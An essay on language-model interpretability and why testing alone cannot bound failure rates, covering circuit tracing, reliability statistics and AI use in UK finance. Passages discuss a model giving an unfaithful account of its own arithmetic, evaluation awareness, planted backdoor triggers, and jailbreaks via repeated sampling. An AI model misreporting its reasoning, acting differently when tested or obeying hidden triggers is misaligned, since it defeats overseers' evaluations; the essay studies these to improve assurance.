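# Why it matters to understand the inner workings of AI models used in the economy, medicine and government

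## What would it mean to understand a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Banks, hospitals, government offices and software companies now use these models in their daily work. The companies that build the models can describe exactly how they trained them, but they cannot explain in detail how a finished model gets from a particular input to a particular output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying what happens inside the model. It is hard to judge how much depends on its success without first settling what there is to know about a model. People use the word "understanding" for anything from reliably detecting one kind of problem to fully explaining how the model works.

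### Why nobody writes a model's behaviour

Ordinary software does what it does because somebody wrote the instructions. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that option. Nobody wrote comparable instructions into a language model. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

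A language model starts as a network of simple arithmetic units, arranged in layers, with billions of adjustable numbers that govern how strongly the units affect one another. These numbers are random at first, so the output is too. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares the result with the token that actually follows. The program then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. After a great many repetitions, the network predicts well. Further training on example conversations and on ratings of answers turns it into an assistant. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm. The finished model can name state capitals and add two numbers, although the engineers wrote no rules for doing either.

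Amodei compares these choices with a gardener's choices of species, water, sunlight and perhaps a trellis. The results are unpredictable in both cases, but a developer can read every number in a model, change any of them and rerun the same input as often as needed. No botanist or neuroscientist can do this with a living thing. Understanding a model evidently takes more than having its numbers. Anthropic has all of Claude's, but its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

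### What is inside, and how researchers read it

Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers just described, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and they change with every word.

Researchers got their first clear view of a network's parts and steps in image-recognition networks. Amodei recounts that between 2014 and 2020, Olah and others found individual neurons (the network's small arithmetic units) that responded to cars, and others that responded to wheels. The car neuron combined signals from wheel neurons that were active in the region below the car with other visual signals. The strength of the connection from a wheel neuron to the car neuron is a weight, and the car neuron's response to one photograph is an activation. A pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such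 as "wheel", is a feature. Connected features that together carry out one step, such as detecting a car from wheels and other signals, form a circuit. Olah named the attempt to identify such parts and steps mechanistic interpretability.

Language models turned out to be messier. Anthropic's researchers began studying them in 2021 and quickly found some basic mechanisms for copying text and continuing a sequence. They also found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, describes superposition as perhaps the most significant obstacle to understanding the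 models.

An example with two neurons shows how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The two neurons' activations can be plotted as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a plane, where each concept has its own direction. Two concepts fit at right angles without interfering with each other. Three also fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A concept present at strength 1 then registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, but a threshold that discards negative values removes this error. Errors remain only when two of the concepts occur together, in which case each registers as 0.5 instead of 1. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so this rarely happens and the arrangement is worthwhile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, covers a toy model of this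 kind, in which rarely active features share a space with fewer dimensions than there are features.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In its standard form it takes a list of activations x and converts it into a much longer list f, by the rule f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. From f it then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original. Training minimises

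‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active entry in f, so the network learns to describe each moment of processing with only a few entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. One label Amodei cites is "genres of music that express discontent".

In October 2023 Anthropic's team applied the method to a model with a single layer, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. By 2024 the team had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more, which would make those features a small fraction of the total. The method may also be looking for the wrong kind of feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review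 of the field, lists as unsolved whether sparsity is the right proxy for interpretability.

Once researchers have found a feature, they can strengthen or weaken it to see how the output changes, a technique called steering. The best-known example is "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also use steering to test a feature's label, which is somebody's guess from a set of examples. If the guess is right, strengthening the feature should shift the output toward what the label describes.

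Probes are an older and simpler method. Suppose a company wants a warning whenever its model makes up an answer. Researchers collect a few thousand answers, mark which ones are made up, and record the model's activations for each. They then fit a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm above some threshold. Sparse probing, the technique in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limits the classifier to a few neurons, which also helps locate where the model holds the information. Probes are attractive because they require no theory of how the model works, but for the same reason they can show only that the activations contain some information. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

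### From Dallas to Austin

None of these tools shows how one feature leads to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that addressed this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours.

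The method starts with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to imitate the model's layers that process information at each token. Substituting the imitation for the original layers gives a "replacement model" whose parts have readable labels. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong and hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. With these adjustments, the total input to a feature t is the sum, over all earlier features s, of a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Each product is one arrow in a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph and group related features by hand. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained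 by about a fifth.

One of their prompts was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model may have memorised the ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training data, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer would be the same either way, so a reader couldn't tell from it which method the model used.

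In the graph, features for "Dallas" feed features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" feed a group labelled "say a capital", because it raises the probability of the model naming one. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips "Texas", so both hypotheses are partly right.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, which might reach the same answer in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened but "Texas" stayed active. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed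 the sentence with something that was not a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not produce that result, so a later step in the model must use the state to look up its capital. Features for places other than American states sometimes had to be activated much more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that the circuit handles states more readily than other kinds of place.

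### How the model adds 36 and 59

The second example, addition, is more important for what follows. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues found neither a huge memorised table of sums nor the method taught in school, where one adds the ones, carries and then adds the tens.

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which feeds into "the sum ends in 5". Other paths deal with rough size. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". The last stage combines the two results, and the model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

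The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a lookup table. The model needs such entries because a feature becomes active only when a weighted sum of its inputs rises above a threshold. A single feature that responded directly to any pair of numbers adding up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Together, the first two problems have the same inputs as the last two, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. If both of the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the last two must as well. The model therefore cannot get from the inputs to a general "sum" feature in one step, and features for particular combinations provide the intermediate step.

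Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path largely intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had combined the right size with the last digit of 9 + 9. The opposite test, suppressing "ends in 9", fit less well. By the same logic the model should have answered 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature active outside arithmetic exercises, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. In a citation from the journal *Polymer*, replacing the "6 and 9" feature with a "9 and 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature concerns addition and is not a quirk of one style of prompt.

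The researchers then asked the model in a chat for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, got "95", and asked it to briefly explain its method. The reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with last digits on one path and rough size on another, and showed no sign of the procedure described in the reply.

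The reply correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe what the model did. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A reader who sees only the text can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. An engineer who believed the reply would look for errors in carrying, whereas the mechanism in the graph should fail when the rough estimate is off by five or more, because the nearest number with the right last digit is then the wrong number.

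Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1, and it learned to do arithmetic through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions. Nothing in training forces the two to agree, so the model could describe its method wrongly without lying.

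More recent work suggests that this separation may be general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. This tool measures the average causal effect of each internal activation on later outputs across many contexts, which identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The researchers argue that a model can report and deliberately reason with this limited set of concepts, while most of its processing stays automatic and unavailable for either. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the set in a band of the model's middle layers. If the finding holds up, the lookup table for last digits would plausibly be part of the automatic processing,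 which the model cannot report, just as people cannot report how they keep their balance.

### Four things that go by similar names

Public debate about "transparent" or "explainable" AI often treats several properties as one, although a model can have some without the others. The same small sum helps to distinguish them.

Interpretability, in the sense used so far, is the study of the computation inside the model. For 36 + 59, that means finding the parallel paths the model uses to add the numbers and checking them with experiments.

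Explainability usually concerns a single decision, though *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Traditionally, "interpretable" described models simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree, and "explainability" meant secondary methods for justifying the outputs of more complex models. For language models, the paper distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from local explainability, which accounts for one particular output. A common local method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Applied to a model adding 36 and 59, it might correctly report that the answer depended on both numbers, but it would not show what the model did with them.

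The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It deserves to be taken more seriously than the story about carrying the 1, which came after the answer and so cannot have produced it. Every token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a written step can affect the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might well have used it. But the text is still output, and it can leave out or misstate what produced the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues stress that it remains unclear whether a model's stated reasoning matches how it reached its output.

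Openness determines who can examine a model. Published training code shows how the company trained the model, but it contains nothing about Dallas or last digits. Publishing the weights gives outsiders what they need to run the model and do their own research on it, though the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can use public software such as *circuit-tracer* to find circuits and intervene on them, provided that someone has already trained the imitation layers for that model. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the Anthropic work by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Still, a closed model that its owner has studied closely may be better understood than an open one that nobody has examined.

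### Degrees of understanding

Asking whether anyone understands Claude makes little sense without specifying which behaviour. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples, and is judged by whether it predicts what will happen when researchers intervene. The account of addition meets that standard fairly well for two-digit sums in one model from 2024, but it doesn't explain how the same model summarises a contract.

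Within those limits, understanding comes in degrees. The lowest useful degree comes from one reliable probe, which lets an operator detect a certain property and act on the warning without knowing the mechanism. With a labelled feature that passes a steering test, the operator also knows that the concept affects the output. But labels can mislead. For example, one of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" was more strongly active on the word "synergy".

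A traced circuit, like the one in the Dallas example, goes further because it gives the order of the steps. But the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. The method also succeeded on only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

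Finding a circuit that holds across many prompts is harder than finding one that holds for a single sentence. Researchers could in principle read general rules from the fixed connections between features, but Ameisen and colleagues found large connections between features that are never active together, and these connections have no effect on what the model does. They avoided this problem for the addition of small numbers by considering only the features active on such sums, but had only partial success elsewhere.

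Fully reverse engineering a model would mean explaining all its mechanisms well enough to predict what it does with inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about whether this is realistic for large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still lists the first step, how to divide a network into meaningful parts, as an unsolved problem, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Human labour is also a constraint. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, at a time when models in use already produced reasoning text thousands of words long.

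## Why are good test results not enough?

A company that cannot explain how its model works can still test it. It can give the model thousands of sample requests, count the failures and decide whether there are few enough. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials showed that they work. Anyone who thinks that companies need to see inside their models has to explain where testing falls short. Amodei makes the fullest attempt in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which he published in April 2025. He doesn't number his steps, but they amount to four premises:

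1. AI models will be central to the economy, technology and national security, and will act with a great deal of autonomy.
2. In some of these roles, even a small number of mistakes could be very harmful.
3. Testing a model from the outside cannot show that such mistakes are rare enough.
4. Knowledge of what happens inside the model could.

Amodei concludes that it is "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

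Whether models are central and autonomous is an empirical question, and Amodei was partly forecasting in 2025. How much harm mistakes do is also an empirical question, and the answer varies greatly between suggesting a film and approving a payment. The claim about testing is partly mathematical and partly empirical, since it depends on how people use models and how models behave under test. The claim about understanding models' inner workings is also empirical and has the least evidence. Amodei himself says only that better interpretability "could" improve our ability to set bounds on errors. He also says openly that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so the premises need support from people with less at stake.

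### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all requests. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and a tester can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

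If 1,500 patients took a drug and none had a suspected side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. Drug researchers call this calculation the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials.

By the same rule, showing that a language model fails less than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests still fails ten times a day if it is used a million times a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day, or once in a million requests, takes three million trials without a failure.

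These trials are practical for a program that answers in seconds. Grading the answers is harder, because somebody has to recognise each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The same question applies when one model grades another's answers. If the grader misses half of the failures, the real upper bound on the failure rate is 6/n.

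### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

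They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no other knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another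 million. A tester can justify more confidence only with strong prior reasons, from outside the test, to believe that the program is reliable.

A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, so engineers can learn a lot about how it handles lighter loads by testing a few heavy ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and there is usually no equivalent of a heavier load to test. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Language models also react sharply to small differences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

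Still, testing works better for most uses of language models than the aviation numbers suggest, because few of these uses demand anything like one failure in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test it ten times a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubted that they could in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They now worried more about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the grading. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers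 can show.

Better statistics can help predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added prompts, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They did this without looking inside the model. I would expect methods like this to be good enough for many ordinary products if test requests always resembled real ones.

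### When the tests stop being representative

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, and if the model behaves the same way in the trials as in use.

The requests a model receives can change after release. Suppose a benefits office's model misreads every form of a type that makes up one in a million test cases. A tester who runs 300,000 trials will probably not see one. Then the law changes, and one form in a thousand is of this type. At a million uses a day, the model now fails a thousand times a day, although the model itself hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limit, since they assume that test and real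 prompts come from the same source.

A bound on a model's failure rate, estimated from randomly chosen requests, does not hold for attackers, because they do not pick requests at random. They look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Amodei notes that jailbreaks can only be found by trying, so a thousand failed attempts don't show how many exist. Sometimes an attacker only needs to repeat a request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, without any jailbreak. When they took a single answer to each, built from the most probable token at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 is easy to miss in a test, but someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63%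 chance of producing it.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Three hundred thousand trials without a failure then show only that failures are rare during tests, and running more trials doesn't reveal how the model behaves in use. Developers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness" and have begun to measure it. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is obviously unreliable.

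A model can behave well in tests and differently in use without being aware that it is doing so. Somebody who tampers with its training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model to different behaviour. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who doesn't know the string will almost certainly never type it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask whether auditors can find backdoors by black-box testing alone, and argue that without interpretability nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve.

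Testers can partly address the first two problems by sampling real requests after release and by hiring people to attack the model before others do. Neither remedy works if the model's behaviour under test is misleading, and this is where Amodei's case for interpretability is strongest. He proposes that developers treat interpretability like a hidden exam. Rewarding a model for good behaviour during training may teach it only to appear well behaved, but evidence from its inner workings stays independent as long as nobody trains the model on it. Even consulting this evidence too often while adjusting the training would gradually reduce its independence. Anthropic aims for such checks to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

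### When inside knowledge supports a prediction

The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how knowing a model's inner workings could reduce the number of checks needed. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. If the model always combined a path that finds the last digit with a path that estimates the rough size of the sum, an engineer could check the 100 possible pairs of last digits, confirm that the estimate is never off by as much as five, and know that all 8,100 answers are right, including those for sums nobody had tried.

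This argument assumes that the model always uses the same path, so its conclusion fails for any sums where a different path takes over. The researchers' account was also incomplete, since one of their interventions did not give the answer the account implied. Partly understanding a model can therefore help testers decide where to look for errors. It can also support a claim that a certain mechanism exists, but not a claim that the model will never do something, because the unexplained part might do it.

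Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used their understanding of how these networks work to prove mathematically that each was right at least a certain fraction of the time. Running every possible input would also prove this, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing shorter proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave guarantees closer to the networks' actual accuracy. This is good evidence that the fourth premise can be true. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. A proof has to allow for the worst combined effect of these errors, and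 there is no reason to expect fewer of them in a larger network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analyzing the algorithm it has learned, without needing an example of the failure. This is a less demanding goal than proof. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a second algorithm produces the estimate from a formal explanation of the network, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. So far, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling for simple, very wide networks with random weights, which have not learned anything yet. Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full explanation.

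Even cruder knowledge of a model's internals already helps measure how often it fails. Angell and colleagues used steering to build an unsafe version of a model that gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that is a thousand times more likely in the unsafe version thus counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had repeatedly sampled the original model. They had to know what kind of harm to look for, though not why the model gave harmful answers, so the method cannot reveal a failure that nobody has thought of.

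Methods that use a model's internals do not always give the best estimates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs in small models. Searching for inputs that produce the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, though both worked better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that one extrapolation method splits activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent, which biases the estimate when they are not.

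### How aviation certifies software

US guidance in force in 1993 called for airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, but left software faults out of that figure. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178B, set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method of estimating them could be trusted enough. Instead, it set out good practice for development and documentation. It also required tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. Engineers can plan these tests only by reading the code. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing for its most critical systems, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

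A language model offers much less to inspect. Its developers can document the data, the training and the tests, but no engineer wrote the conditions by which it decides. The available evidence is therefore mostly about the development process, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that such evidence proves little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. On this comparison, interpretability would supply the design evidence that is standard in aviation.

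Aircraft engineers could read every line of their programs and still could not show that the failure rate was low enough. Even a mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped, and that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Amodei's fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it means that there will be fewer surprises than if it means that we can calculate a failure rate.

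A narrower claim is easier to support. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers must state exactly what they are claiming. "This assistant is safe" is too vague to check, but an engineer can check that the assistant cannot transfer more than £500, perhaps without examining the model.

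### Limiting harm from the outside

The best reply to Amodei rests on that possibility. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed more safety than that, separate mechanisms had to provide it.

An operator can treat a language model in the same way, by placing a short, ordinary program between the model and the bank to block any transfer above £500. The program will block the transfer whether the model has made a mistake, followed an attacker's prompt or behaved well only during testing. It deals with all three problems that undermine the 3/n bound, and nobody needs to know anything about features or circuits to use it.

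Staged release makes tests more realistic. If a company releases its model for 1% of a million daily uses, it gets 10,000 real trials a day, or 300,000 in a month, and any failure harms far fewer people than it would after a full release. But the count starts again when the company changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a single bad fix can make a program, so a month without failures in the old version is weak evidence that the new version is reliable.

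Having several models vote on each decision is less dependable than it looks. Suppose three models vote, and each fails once in a thousand cases. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three cases in a million. If they always fail on the same cases, the vote will fail as often as a single model. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program that different people had written. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so all versions tend to fail on them. Using different versions still improved reliability, but by much less than it would have with independent failures. Language models that learned from much of the same text may well share even more of their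 mistakes.

Monitoring and hard limits work best when somebody can recognise a failure in time to stop or reverse it. An oversized transfer is easy to recognise, but a wrongly rejected benefit claim looks just like a correctly rejected one, and the error may come to light months later or not at all. If a supervisor checked every decision from scratch, the model would save very little work. In jobs like this, the operator relies on the model's judgement and can't tell whether it was sound by limiting what the model may do.

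## What does opacity cost in finance and infrastructure?

Amodei writes that AI systems are "simply not used" in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour. If he is right, opacity is already depriving banks and utilities of useful work. But firms might also use the models anyway and depend on judgements that nobody has checked. Finance is a good place to find out which is happening, because British regulators regularly ask firms what they use AI for and how well they understand it.

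### What financial firms use AI for

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75% used AI. The most common type was gradient boosting, which combines the results of many small decision trees and made up 32% of uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17%. Firms rated 71% of these uses as low materiality, meaning that little depended on them, and 12% as high. Legal and human resources departments relied most on foundation models relative to other kinds of AI.

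The regulators published the next survey in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of 196 firms now used AI and that generative AI made up 56% of their systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns against close comparison with 2024, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms. Still, the different mix of firms is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

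Eighty percent of firms had also begun to use agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools instead of just answering a question. Firms used them for tasks such as coding, internal paperwork and messages to customers. Most agents recommended an action and left the decision to a person. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, so the two figures don't show whether autonomy changed.

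In 2024, 34% of firms claimed "complete understanding" of the AI they used and 46% only partial understanding. Nobody fully understands a language model's mechanisms, so the 34% presumably meant that they knew a system's data, method and limits. Firms attributed the gaps in their understanding mainly to models bought from other companies. In 2026, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house. For bought systems, only 24% did, while 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Bought systems made up 39% of all systems but 53% of those with high materiality, so firms depend more on outside suppliers when the stakes are higher.

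### What a bank's validators have to show

A bank that prices loans with a faulty model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices, so banks have models checked by people who did not build them. This is called model risk management. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, described it in guidance known as SR 11-7, which gave the industry much of its vocabulary. Validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

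"Conceptual soundness" means that a model's design makes sense. To check a model that predicts which borrowers will default, a validator asks why the developers chose income, debt and payment history as inputs, whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's present customers, and when the method's assumptions fail. She then changes one input at a time. If the predicted risk falls as a borrower's debts rise, she has probably found a fault, even if the model's overall accuracy is good. Examining the design as well as the results lets her find such a fault before any loan goes bad.

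Little of this works for a general-purpose language model. Suppose the bank uses one to summarise company accounts for its loan officers. The supplier trained the model to predict text, not to judge which figures matter to a lender, and seldom discloses all the training data. The input can be any text, so the bank has no short list of inputs to justify. Changing a word shows how the model responds to that word in that document, but reveals little about how it will treat the next one. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version that the bank has not tested.

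Banks bought models from outside suppliers long before language models existed. SR 11-7 told them to ask the supplier for evidence about a model's design and, if the supplier kept the design secret, to rely more on comparing the model with others and checking how its output changed when they varied the inputs. But the seller of a credit score knew how it calculated the score. The developer of a language model could hand over everything it has, including the weights, and the bank's validator still wouldn't learn how the model chooses which figures to include in a summary.

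Some rules also fit these models better than others. SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", which a written summary is not. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used a broader definition in its statement SS1/23 that includes qualitative outputs, so a language model fits it more easily. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA decided in October 2026 to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. The FCA wants firms to have controls, in proportion to the risk, that ensure decisions can be explained. It also found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI.

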